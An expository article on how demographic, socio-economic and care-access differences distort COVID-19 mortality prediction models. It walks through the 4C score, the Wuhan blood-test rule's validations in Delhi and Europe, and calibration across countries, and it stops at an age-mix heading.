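# Demographic, Socio-economic and Healthcare-Access Bias in Models That Predict Pandemic Patient Outcomes

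## What do these models predict, and when is a prediction biased?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built hundreds of statistical and machine-learning models to predict which patients would die, need a ventilator or go to intensive care. Each model learns from the records of past patients, called the training population. Doctors then use it on other people, called the deployment population. The two populations may differ in age, sex, wealth and access to tests, beds and treatment. These differences can distort the predictions, sometimes for everybody and sometimes mainly for one group. Researchers call this distortion bias, though the word has several meanings.

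### From admission data to a risk

A typical model uses the information a hospital has on the day a patient arrives. One of the best-known examples is the 4C Mortality Score, which Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) derived in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* from the records of 35,463 adults admitted to hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales between February and May 2020. The score uses age, sex, the number of other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, level of consciousness and two blood values, urea and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation). Each adds points, up to a total of 21.

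A 72-year-old man with one other illness is alert and breathing 24 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 90% on room air, a urea of 8 mmol/L and a C-reactive protein of 120 mg/L. He gets 6 points for age, 1 for sex and 7 for everything else, for a total of 14. In a later group of 22,361 patients, 31% of those with 9 to 14 points died in hospital. A 45-year-old woman with one other illness and the same readings gets 7 points, and about 10% of patients with 4 to 8 points died. The score is meant to help doctors decide how far to escalate treatment and help hospitals allocate their resources.

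The points are rounded weights from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here p is the predicted risk, each x is one fact about the patient, each b is the weight of that fact, and a is the intercept, which sets the general level of risk. A related model, 4C Deterioration, predicts whether a patient will die, need help with breathing, or move to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists its weights, including 0.745 for already being on oxygen and 0.244 for being male. A weight of 0.745 multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which would raise a patient's risk from 30% to 47%. The full model also has curved terms for age and the blood values. Changing the intercept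 raises or lowers every patient's risk without changing how patients rank against each other.

A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Death in hospital is a common and fairly reliable label, but researchers still have to make decisions about how to assign it. In the 4C training data, 1,275 patients had no recorded outcome, and Knight and colleagues counted them as alive.

### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

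Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients in the right order of risk. Statisticians measure it with the C statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it by pairing every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not, then calculating the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. Suppose two patients with predicted risks of 60% and 30% die, and two with 40% and 10% survive. Three of the four pairs are in the right order (the exception is 30% against 40%), so C is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

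The 4C Mortality Score, a simple sum of points, had an AUC of 0.77 in the later patients in its study. Knight and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a more flexible machine-learning method, with more inputs, and their AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.78.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, so it depends on the cut-off score the hospital chooses. Of the later 4C patients, 6,729 died. With a cut-off of 9 points, the model flags 6,223 of them, a sensitivity of 92.5%, but it flags 71% of all admitted patients. With a cut-off of 15 points, it flags only 19% of patients and 38% of those who died. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. At 15 points, specificity is 90% and positive predictive value is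 62%.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about 10 of them should have the outcome. The crudest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If 100 patients have an average predicted risk of 30%, the expected number of deaths is 30. If 21 die, the ratio is 0.7 and the model has over-predicted deaths.

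The C statistic reflects none of this. Halving all four risks in the example above leaves C at 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change the AUC, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then be steered away from major surgery.

In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested the 4C Mortality Score on six hospital or national cohorts. Its pooled C statistic was 0.80, the best of the eight models they compared, but 29% fewer patients died than it predicted. The confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.45 to 1.11, so the score may not over-predict on average, but the ratio clearly varied widely between cohorts.

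Inaccurate risk estimates matter because doctors act on them. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British heart disease models that ranked people by risk about equally well (AUC 0.771 and 0.776). The model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% ten-year risk, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

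An O:E of 1 does not guarantee accurate predictions either, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The calibration slope can detect one such pattern. It is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right, and below 1 when the risks are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. In the data of de Jong and colleagues, a Chinese model by Xie and co-workers had an O:E of 0.96 but a slope of 0.45.

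Errors in different social groups can also cancel out, and neither number necessarily shows this. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk of death, and so predicts 40 deaths. If 30 of the 100 poorer patients and 10 of the 100 richer patients die, the total matches the prediction, but the O:E is 1.5 among the poorer patients and 0.5 among the richer ones.

### What counts as bias

"Bias" has at least three meanings. It can mean systematic error, where predicted risks are on average too high or too low by more than chance would explain. It can mean that a model performs worse for one group, for example with a lower sensitivity for women than for men. It can also mean unfair consequences, where decisions based on the model leave some group worse off without good reason. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this third meaning in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for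 medical image analysis*, where they warn of "a systematic difference in the treatment of different groups". In *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) describe how Rajkomar and co-workers divide fairness into equal performance (the same sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value in each group), equal benefit to patients, and equal allocation of resources.

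A model can have one of these faults without the others. A score that over-predicts death by the same proportion in every group has a systematic error but no group difference in calibration. A score with perfect calibration in every group can still do harm, depending on how the hospital uses it. Knight and colleagues mention in their 2021 study that doctors in Britain used 4C risks to guide antiviral treatment. In that use, a group with higher predicted risks is more likely to get the drug. If a hospital short of ventilators treated a high risk of death as a reason to pass a patient over, the same group would be less likely to get ventilators, even though the predictions were accurate. Using such scores for triage at all is also a problem because, as de Jong and colleagues point out, a high risk of dying is not the same as a good chance of benefiting from intensive care.

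A difference between groups in the data is not itself an error. Canadian estimates of the share of infected people who die range from under 0.1% in children and younger adults to 25.7% at 80 and over, according to *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*. A model that gave everyone the same risk would be wrong about nearly everyone. Likewise, if poorer patients really die more often, a model that gives them a higher risk is accurate, even if the reasons for the gap are unjust.

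Problems arise when the recorded gap between groups of patients differs from the real one. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a model whose label is admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits some kinds of patient less readily than others who are just as ill, the model learns that pattern from the label. Its predicted risks may then match the admissions perfectly and still be wrong about who needed intensive care.

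Gaps in measured performance between groups also need careful interpretation. *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that the C statistic depends on both the model's validity in a group and the group's case mix (its make-up by age, sex, other illnesses and severity). Among patients who are all over 80, for example, age does little to separate those who die from those who live, so C will tend to be lower even if every predicted risk is right.

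### What changes between training and use

Case mix is one of several things that can differ between the training and deployment populations. Dataset shift is the general term for any difference between the two populations' data that can change a model's performance. Examples of four kinds arose during the pandemic.

- The patients can be different. In the cohorts of de Jong and colleagues the mean age was 45 at one hospital in Iowa and 71 in Portugal.
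- The outcome rate can be different. Their Swedish and Mexican patients were about equally old on average (57 and 59), but 12% of the Swedish patients died and 46% of the Mexican ones.
- The link between predictors and outcome can be different. Once British hospitals began giving corticosteroids to patients who needed oxygen, the same low oxygen reading no longer had to mean the same risk of death.
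- The recording can be different. British hospitals do not routinely measure lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, at admission, so Knight and colleagues could calculate the Xie score, which requires it, for fewer than 10% of their patients.

Real cases are rarely this simple. Age cannot explain much of the gap between Sweden and Mexico, but severity on arrival, treatment and admission rules may all have differed. A shift also does not always make predictions worse. Knight and colleagues found that the 4C Mortality Score still had a C statistic of 0.78 in the second British wave, when steroids were widely used, and they saw no need to adjust it for that period.

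When a shift harms a model, calibration often suffers. Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that a model from a setting where the outcome is common may over-predict risk where it is rarer. The intercept in the formula above then no longer fits. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's risks to the outcomes in a new population, can start with the intercept. To know whether a model needs recalibration, researchers have to test the finished model on patients from a different place or time, which is called external validation.

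### How many models there were, and how good

Few of the pandemic's models were soundly tested in that way. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest count. It is a living systematic review, which means it is updated as new studies appear. The fourth and final update dates from July 2022, but its searches stop at 17 February 2021, so it covers roughly the first year of the pandemic. It includes 412 studies with 731 models or validations. Of these, 606 concerned prognosis, made up of 381 new models and 225 external validations of existing ones.

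The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 models (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. "Risk of bias" here refers to flaws in a study's methods that make its reported results unreliable, usually overstating how well the model performs. A high rating does not mean that a model was unfair to anyone.

The most common flaw was too little data, in 67% of cases. The median new model used data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. A model built on so few patients can easily overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its own sample. Knight and colleagues suspected overfitting in scores from small hospital cohorts in Wuhan. Researchers showed a calibration plot for only 152 of the 593 models for patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis, so readers have no plot for judging whether the predicted risks were right for about three quarters of these models. Among studies at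 low risk of bias, C statistics ran from 0.77 to 0.93 in development and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validation, which gives an idea of how much development results overstate performance. All 22 of those validations came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre.

The review found less serious problems with who was in the data, but much remains unclear. Some 92% of the models and validations used data from one country. Many studies did not report participants' average age or the share of men. In those that did, average age ranged from 38 to 84 years and the share of men from 1% to 95%. For 18% of the models and validations, the reviewers saw a high risk that the participants did not represent the patients the model was for, and for another 19% the description was too vague to judge. Wynants and colleagues also found selection bias, which arises when some kinds of patient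 are more likely than others to enter the data. Some studies, for example, excluded everyone who had neither recovered nor died by the closing date. The remaining 63% of models and validations had a low risk of bias in their choice of participants. However, this rating does not cover performance in separate social groups, so it provides little evidence about whether a model works equally well for rich and poor patients.

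The reviewers judged eight models adequate and worth testing further. Four are the Qcovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the general British population, separately for men and women. Their predictors include ethnic group and deprivation. At external validation, they underestimated the risk for high-risk patients until researchers recalibrated them.

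## How well do the models work away from where they were trained?

One of the first models for predicting death from COVID-19 came from Wuhan in early 2020, and researchers in India, the Netherlands, France and New York tested it on their own patients. It predicted too many deaths in Delhi and missed most deaths in the Netherlands. Tests of other models are less discouraging, as many still rank patients by risk fairly well in new hospitals, but the risks they predict can be far too high or too low.

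### A rule from three blood tests

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 infected patients in the Wuhan region. Their software searched the laboratory values for those that best separated the patients who died from those who lived, and picked three: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), the enzyme that British hospitals do not routinely measure; C-reactive protein, which is also part of the 4C score; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. High LDH, high C-reactive protein and a low lymphocyte percentage each point to a higher risk of death.

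The rule is a small decision tree that a doctor can follow without a computer. The doctor compares one blood value with a fixed cut-off, follows the branch for a higher or lower value to the next comparison, and ends at a prediction of survival or death. Because the rule gives no probability, researchers cannot check its calibration and can only count how often its predictions are right.

Yan and colleagues reported that the three markers predicted the deaths of individual patients more than 10 days in advance with over 90% accuracy. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022) reports that Yan's team trained and tested the model on 375 patients, of whom 201 recovered and 174 (46%) died. Few hospitals elsewhere had a death rate close to that.

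### The test in Delhi

Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, collected the records of 841 patients from two COVID-19 hospitals in New Delhi between July and October 2020. Only 120 patients (14%) had results for all three blood tests the model needs, so it could not be used for the other 721. Makhija and colleagues call missing test results one of the biggest obstacles to using such models where resources are scarce. They also think the models could help most in these places, since India has one doctor for every 1,456 people.

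Of the 120 patients, 25 died and 95 went home. The percentages that Makhija and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Delhi patients | Number | Rule was right for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Survived, mild illness | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Survived, moderate illness | 42 | 31 | 74% |
| Survived, severe illness | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| All survivors | 95 | 62 | 65% |

The rule predicted death for 55 patients, including nearly all of those who died, but 33 of the 55 recovered. It was right for 84 of the 120 patients, or 70%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 79%, but would be useless for triage. The 33 false alarms could lead to avoidable deaths if a hospital took a prediction of death to mean that treatment was hopeless.

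It is harder to say how much worse the rule did in Delhi than in Wuhan, because Makhija and colleagues give the Wuhan figures as 100% for survival prediction and 81% for mortality prediction, which can be read in two ways. If these are the shares of actual survivors and actual deaths that the rule got right, it did much worse in Delhi for survivors (65%) and slightly better for deaths (88%). If they are the shares of its predictions that were correct, it did almost as well in Delhi when predicting survival (62 of 65, or 95%) and far worse when predicting death (22 of 55, or 40%). On both readings, the rule predicted too many deaths in Delhi.

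The later paper, by Bhatia and colleagues (2022), wrongly gives the same 65% as the rule's accuracy in predicting severity. The 65% is the share of survivors for whom the rule predicted survival. The grades of mild, moderate and severe come from the Indian health ministry's definitions, not from the rule.

### How much of this is case mix?

The 65% is an average over mild, moderate and severe cases, so it depends on how many of each there were. Suppose the rule keeps exactly the same accuracy at each level of severity, but 70% of the survivors had mild illness, 25% moderate and 5% severe. Its accuracy for survivors is then

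$$0.70 \times 91.3\% + 0.25 \times 73.8\% + 0.05 \times 33.3\% \approx 84\%$$

The overall figure has risen by 19 percentage points, although the rule works no better for any kind of patient than before.

The mix of patients in the two hospitals was probably closer to this example than to the 120 who had the tests. Bhatia and colleagues describe 815 patients from the same hospitals between July and December 2020, of whom 390 had mild, 160 moderate and 84 severe illness, and 181 died. Of the survivors, 62% had mild illness and 13% severe, compared with 24% and 32% of the tested survivors. Reweighting the rule's results to this mix gives about 79%. This assumes that the rule would do as well on untested mild patients as on the 23 tested ones, which is unknown.

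Doctors may have ordered the full set of blood tests mainly for people who looked ill, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate was about the same in the tested group (21%) and the larger group (22%). The evaluation shows how the rule performed in patients whose doctors had ordered three particular blood tests, and these patients differed from Delhi's COVID-19 patients in general.

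Reweighting does not help with the severe cases. The rule predicted death for 20 of the 30 patients who were severely ill but recovered. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in this group is wide, about 19% to 51%, but even the upper end is poor. These patients are the hardest to classify because their blood values on arrival may be much the same as those of patients who die.

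Bhatia and colleagues responded by training new models on Delhi patients. Their mortality model uses gradient-boosted decision trees and 33 inputs. Among 73 patients kept out of the training data, it correctly classified 28 of 33 who died and 35 of 40 who survived. The team had balanced the survivors so that mild, moderate and severe cases were about equally common. Adjusted to that mix, the Wuhan rule's accuracy among Delhi survivors would be about 66%, so the local model's 88% probably reflects a real gain and not easier patients. But the 40 survivors are a small sample from the same hospitals as the training data, and it is unknown how the Delhi model would do in another city.

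Missing test results limited the new models too. Bhatia and colleagues left LDH out of their second model, which predicts severe illness, because only 305 patients had an LDH value and other combinations of markers kept more patients in the data. They also built shorter versions of both models using the ten most useful inputs, which ranked patients about as well as the full versions (AUC 0.91 for death and 0.93 for severity). The shorter versions are more practical for hospitals that cannot measure 33 inputs on admission.

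### The rule in the Netherlands and France

*Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published the Wuhan rule, also published replications by teams in the Netherlands, France and New York. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues (2021) reported the Dutch one in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. The French team, Dupuis and co-workers, studied patients in intensive care.

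The Dutch, French and Wuhan data are public. In *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to all three datasets and compared it with a model that uses only the patient's age. The table gives their results, with those of Makhija and colleagues for Delhi in the last row.

| Patients | Death rate | Survivors the rule got right | Deaths the rule got right | AUC of the rule | AUC of age alone |
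|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan (344) | 45% | 94% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Netherlands (305) | 20% | 92% | 27% | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| France, intensive care (116) | 36% | 81% | 39% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Delhi (120) | 21% | 65% | 88% | – | – |

In the Netherlands, the rule correctly identified the survivors but missed nearly three quarters of the deaths, the reverse of its results in Delhi. Age alone ranked the Dutch patients by risk clearly better than the rule did. Age also did better in France, though with 116 patients the difference could be due to chance. Doctors in either country would have had little reason to order blood tests just to use this rule.

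Outside Wuhan, blood values differed less between patients who died and those who survived, which may explain why predictions were less accurate. In the Wuhan data, the median LDH was 558 U/L in patients who died and 251 in survivors, so a single cut-off separates most of them. The medians were 443 and 314 in the Dutch data, and 493 and 389 in the French data. Median lymphocyte percentages for deaths and survivors were 6% and 24% in Wuhan, 11% and 15% in the Netherlands, and 9% in both French groups. The Wuhan data consisted largely of people who were very ill and people who were not, whereas the French patients were all very ill and in intensive care.

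Other models also did worse in the French data, which supports this explanation. Age alone ranked patients less well there than in the other two datasets. So did a new model that Chatterjee and colleagues had built on other patients, with an AUC of 0.91 in Wuhan, 0.81 in the Netherlands and 0.66 in France. Much of the Wuhan rule's poor result in France therefore reflects how alike the patients were, and only part of it reflects a weakness in the rule. The Dutch result is stronger evidence against the rule, because age alone and the new model both did reasonably well on the same patients.

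The timing of the blood tests may also have played a part. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, report that Yan's team trained its model on the last blood sample of each patient's stay. A model that has learned what blood values look like shortly before death could easily miss newly admitted patients who will die two weeks later, which would fit the Dutch pattern. However, Makhija and colleagues describe the Wuhan values as admission values, which conflicts with this account.

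### Why did it go wrong in Delhi?

Makhija and colleagues suggest that the differences between Wuhan, Delhi and the Netherlands may be due to unequal access to medical care, differences in age and sex, and differences in the normal range of the blood values, which could come from genes or laboratory methods. They did not test these explanations.

Average age is unlikely to explain the rule's errors in Delhi. The patients tested there had a mean age of 57, compared with 59 in the Wuhan team's published data, which de Jong and colleagues used in their meta-analysis. The share of men differed more, at 71% in Delhi and 60% in Wuhan, but the rule does not use sex, and it is hard to see how this difference would cause 33 false predictions of death. The spread of ages could still matter. In the Wuhan data, the median age was 51 among survivors and 70 among patients who died, so the blood markers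 may partly have been a proxy for age.

The genetic argument rests on a variant that affects LDH levels in the blood. The rarer version has a frequency of 0.48 in Europeans, 0.21 in South Asians and 0.13 in East Asians. The rule predicted too many deaths in Delhi and too few in the Netherlands. If the variant were the main cause, Indian and Dutch patients should both differ from those in Wuhan in the same direction, the Dutch more strongly. Makhija and colleagues also mention that 1.5% of known cases in India and 3.8% in China were fatal, but these figures depend heavily on how many mild infections a country detects.

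Differences in laboratory testing would better explain the Delhi results. The Delhi hospitals, and probably the Wuhan one, used LDH kits with different normal ranges, so Makhija and colleagues had to convert their values before applying the rule. If the converted values were somewhat too high, the rule would predict too many deaths, identifying most of the patients who died but also wrongly predicting death for many survivors, as it did in Delhi. The same pattern would appear if treatment had improved between January and September 2020, so that more patients with alarming blood values survived.

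Access to care could shift the results in either direction. Patients who reach hospital late arrive sicker, with worse blood values, while those who cannot get a bed or a ventilator die with values that others would survive. The study has no data on how long patients waited or what treatment they received, so it cannot show whether either happened. Place, period, laboratory kit, treatment and patients all differed between Wuhan and Delhi, and 120 patients are too few to separate their effects. A better test would measure blood from both groups with the same kit and compare patients of the same age and severity with access to the same treatment.

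### Flattering results at home

A fall in performance abroad can also mean that the original figure was too high. For example, Bai and colleagues used data from 1,352 patients at another Wuhan hospital to build a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. With five blood markers, it had an AUC of 0.99 in Wuhan. A version with four of the markers had an AUC of 0.86 when they tested it on 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany.

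The 0.99 is suspicious because Bai and colleagues randomly split their patients into 90% for training and 10% for testing at least 15,000 times "to construct the most accurate model". Each test set would contain about 13 deaths. A team that tries thousands of splits and keeps the best result will find one in which nearly all the patients who died get high scores, partly by luck. The German figure is more believable but very imprecise, since only nine of the 81 patients died. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1. Bai and colleagues stress that their model was right for 97% of the Würzburg patients, but predicting that everyone would survive would have been right for 89%.

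The patient descriptions are at least as informative as the AUC. The Würzburg patients were nine years older on average, and 27% were critically ill on arrival, compared with 5% in Wuhan. Yet the death rates were almost the same, at 11% and 10%. Patients who appeared equally ill evidently did not face the same risk of death in the two hospitals, perhaps because of differences in treatment, timing or how doctors graded severity.

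The death rate of 10% is also far below the 46% among the patients of Yan and colleagues, although both groups came from Wuhan in the first months of 2020 and had an average age of 58 or 59. A model that learned its general level of risk from one group would have been badly wrong for the other.

A model can even fail inside a single hospital. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* (Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea behind the Wuhan rule to patients from one hospital in Brescia, Italy. Its model combined LDH, C-reactive protein and the lymphocyte count with age and sex. The AUC was 0.91 in the small group used to build the model. In a second group of 20 critically ill patients, it was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on when in their stay the blood was taken. In a third group it dropped to 0.60 (confidence interval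 0.45 to 0.75).

The third group consisted entirely of critically ill patients, with an average age of 74 among survivors and 77 among those who died. A model with only age and sex did no better there, with an AUC of 0.57, down from 0.80 in the first group. As in French intensive care, the patients were too similar for these predictors to separate survivors from those who died. The samples were small, however. The first group had 30 COVID-19 patients, very few for a model with five inputs, and only 62 of the 288 patients in the third group had all three blood values.

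### Eight models in 18 countries

The meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues is much stronger evidence, because it applied the same methods to eight models and 46,914 patients admitted up to April 2021. The patients came from 27 groups, most of them single hospitals or the participating hospitals of one country. The death rate ranged from 4% to 47% across these groups.

As with Sweden and Mexico, age explains little of that range. Four other groups also had average ages between 56 and 60, but their death rates were 4% at the Albert Einstein Hospital in Brazil, 7% in Russia, 12% at King's College Hospital in London and 47% at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan.

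A model could predict risk accurately for all these groups only if its other inputs captured what made the groups so different. Blood values and oxygen readings can capture how ill people were on arrival, but not whether a ventilator was free.

De Jong and colleagues calculated each model's performance in every group that had recorded the necessary data, then averaged the results. They also calculated a prediction interval, which answers a different question from the confidence interval. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average. The prediction interval shows where the result would probably fall in the next hospital or country that tries the model. These are the figures for the four models that ranked patients best:

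| Model and origin | Groups tested | C statistic in its own training data | Average C statistic in the new data | Range to expect in a new place | Average O:E | Range to expect in a new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score, UK | 6 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.71 | 0.21–2.39 |
| Wang clinical model, China | 24 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Xie model, China | 9 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.96 | 0.21–4.28 |
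| Hu model, China | 16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.41–0.92 | 0.61 | 0.15–2.48 |

The C statistics of the Chinese models fell by 0.11 to 0.16 outside the places where they were trained, while that of the British 4C score did not fall. This may be because the 4C score's large training population came from 260 hospitals, which gave it far less chance to fit the peculiarities of a single place, rather than because British patients resemble the rest of the world more closely. De Jong and colleagues suspect overfitting in the other models, whose average calibration slopes were all below 1, a typical sign of it.

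In new settings, the models were much more reliable at ranking patients by risk than at estimating how high the risk was. A hospital that adopts the 4C score can expect a C statistic between 0.72 and 0.86, which is useful even at the lower end. But if the score predicts 100 deaths there, the actual number could plausibly be from 21 to 239. If the error is the same for every patient, a predicted risk of 30% could correspond to a true risk of about 6% in one hospital and about 70% in another. These ranges are rough because only six groups had the data for the 4C score.

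The Xie model's average O:E of 0.96 doesn't show how well calibrated it is at any single hospital, because overestimates for some places and patients offset underestimates for others. De Jong and colleagues estimated the eight models' results country by country and found that none was well calibrated in every country.

The models also differ in how many hospitals can use them. A simpler model gives up some accuracy but can be used for many more people. The Wang clinical model needs only a patient's age and whether they have a history of high blood pressure or heart disease, so de Jong and colleagues could test it in 24 of the 27 groups. The 4C score was the best at ranking patients, but only six groups had recorded the data it needs, which de Jong and colleagues count against it. The Wuhan rule had the same problem in Delhi, where most patients lacked the necessary blood tests.

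De Jong and colleagues' meta-analysis excluded anyone with no laboratory results from the first 24 hours in hospital, a group that includes some of the patients who matter most for questions of access. It estimated other missing values statistically. Hospitals that did few tests, and patients who got none, therefore count for less in the results. The study compares countries and hospitals but does not separate richer from poorer patients within them. It shows that risk levels vary widely between places, but not how much of this variation comes from unequal care.

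De Jong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use any of the models without updating them locally. This means at least a separate intercept for each country, or even each hospital, and for most models an adjusted slope as well. They want the updating to continue as treatments, vaccination and virus variants change, using new data from hospital registries.

### A model that did travel

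The most encouraging result comes from intensive care. Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, trained gradient-boosted trees on 2,858 patients aged 70 or over in European intensive care units. They then tested the model on 616 patients in the same age group in Asia, Africa and the Americas. The AUC was 0.89 for death in intensive care and 0.86 for death within 30 days. The study gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.89 for the first figure, which is too narrow for a sample of only 616 patients. A more realistic interval is about 0.86 to 0.92, which is still very good.

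The model also performed well within Europe. Mamandipoor and colleagues trained one version without any French patients and tested it on 647 French patients, and it predicted death in intensive care with an AUC of 0.82. They trained another version on patients admitted before December 2020 and tested it on later ones. Its AUC was 0.83, even though mortality in intensive care had risen from 41% to 55%. They also report that most of their models were well calibrated.

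Several features of the study made the task easier than the one in Delhi. All patients were at least 70, with a median age of 75 in Europe and 76 elsewhere, so the model was never trained on old people and then applied to young ones. All had been admitted to intensive care, which removes many differences in severity and in admission rules. All 217 ICUs filled in the same electronic form with the same definitions, and the researchers then converted the measurements to common units, so a mismatch like the one between the LDH kits in Delhi and Wuhan was much less likely to go unnoticed. The researchers also excluded patients whose records had large gaps.

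Another reason for the high AUC is that the model's inputs for predicting death include whether and when a patient was put on a ventilator or given drugs to raise blood pressure. These two treatments in the first two days influenced its predictions more than anything else. The model therefore updates a patient's risk as the illness and treatment progress, whereas the 4C score predicts risk from admission data.

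The model probably did better abroad than in France because patients who died were easier to tell apart from survivors outside Europe. There, 82% of the patients who died had been on a ventilator, compared with 24% of the survivors. In Europe the figures were 89% and 62%. A model that used only whether a patient was ever ventilated would have an AUC of 0.79 outside Europe and 0.63 in Europe. The non-European units also had more patients who survived without any of the major treatments (25%, compared with 13% in Europe), and these patients are easy to tell apart from those who are dying.

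Using treatment to predict outcomes is risky where care is scarce. In a unit with enough ventilators, a patient without one usually does not need it, so the model can reasonably predict a lower risk. But in a unit that has run out, a patient without one may be about to die for lack of it, and the model would then assign a low risk to the patients whom the shortage harms most. The study does not report how often this happened, if at all.

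The good result does not depend entirely on treatment data. Mamandipoor and colleagues also trained a model to identify low-risk patients, those who would survive intensive care without ventilation, blood-pressure drugs, dialysis or a tracheostomy. They removed all treatments from the inputs, and the AUC outside Europe was still 0.86. The strongest predictor was a standard score of organ failure on admission. The label still depends on which treatments patients received, so a shortage could distort it. But the inputs describe the patients' condition, which was evidently similarly informative on several continents.

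The 616 patients came from 20 countries, an average of about 31 per country. The sample is large enough to show that the model ranked the combined group well, but too small to show how it did in any one country. The model could have failed in one country even if its pooled AUC was good. Mamandipoor and colleagues suggest that the model could be especially useful where ventilators and specialists are scarce. To support that, they would need to report results from such places separately, including how many deaths the model predicted and how many occurred.

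## How do differences in age and sex change the predictions?

Few facts about a patient predict death from COVID-19 as well as age does. A model can therefore perform well on patients of mixed ages mainly by telling the old from the young, but be of little use in a hospital where the patients are all about the same age. Sex also predicts death, but much less strongly.

### The risk by age and sex

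The figures below come from *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022). It combines antibody surveys, which show how many people had caught the virus, with estimates of COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived.

| Age | Share of infected people who died | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0023% | 0.0015–0.0039% |
| 30 | 0.057% | 0.042–0.087% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 0.7–1.6% |
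| 90 | 20.3% | 14.7–29.0% |

Between the ages of 30 and 90, the risk grows about 350-fold, doubling roughly every seven years. Differences in the age structure of the population account for 74% of the variation in this risk among 39 countries.

Men with COVID-19 die more often than women of the same age. *Sex differences in the case-fatality rates for COVID-19* (Green, Nitzan and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths per reported case in seven countries. The male rate was 2.11 times the female rate at ages 40 to 49 (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 2.38) and 1.49 times at 80 and over (1.39 to 1.59). Going by the table above, being male adds about as much risk as being four to eight years older.

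The age and sex differences persisted among vaccinated adults. *Risk of COVID-19 death in adults who received booster COVID-19 vaccinations* covers 14.7 million people in England between September 2022 and April 2023. An 80-year-old had 46 times the risk of a 50-year-old (43 to 50), and women had 0.63 times the risk of men (0.60 to 0.66).

The age gradient is much flatter among people in hospital, probably because hospitals admit young people only when they are unusually ill. Kartsonaki, Baillie and colleagues (2023) found in *Characteristics and outcomes of an international cohort of 600 000 hospitalized patients* that each extra ten years of age multiplied the death rate by 1.49, and being male multiplied it by 1.23. A 60-year age difference therefore multiplies the death rate by 11, rather than by 350.

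Age still accounts for much of the predictive power of hospital models. Ikemura, Bellin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Automated Machine Learning to Predict the Mortality of Patients With COVID-19*, trained models on 48 variables from 4,313 patients in New York, and age was the second most important variable in their best single models, after systolic blood pressure. In *Disease progression of 213 patients hospitalized with Covid-19 in the Czech Republic*, five published models predicted death no better than age alone, and some did notably worse.

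### A different age mix

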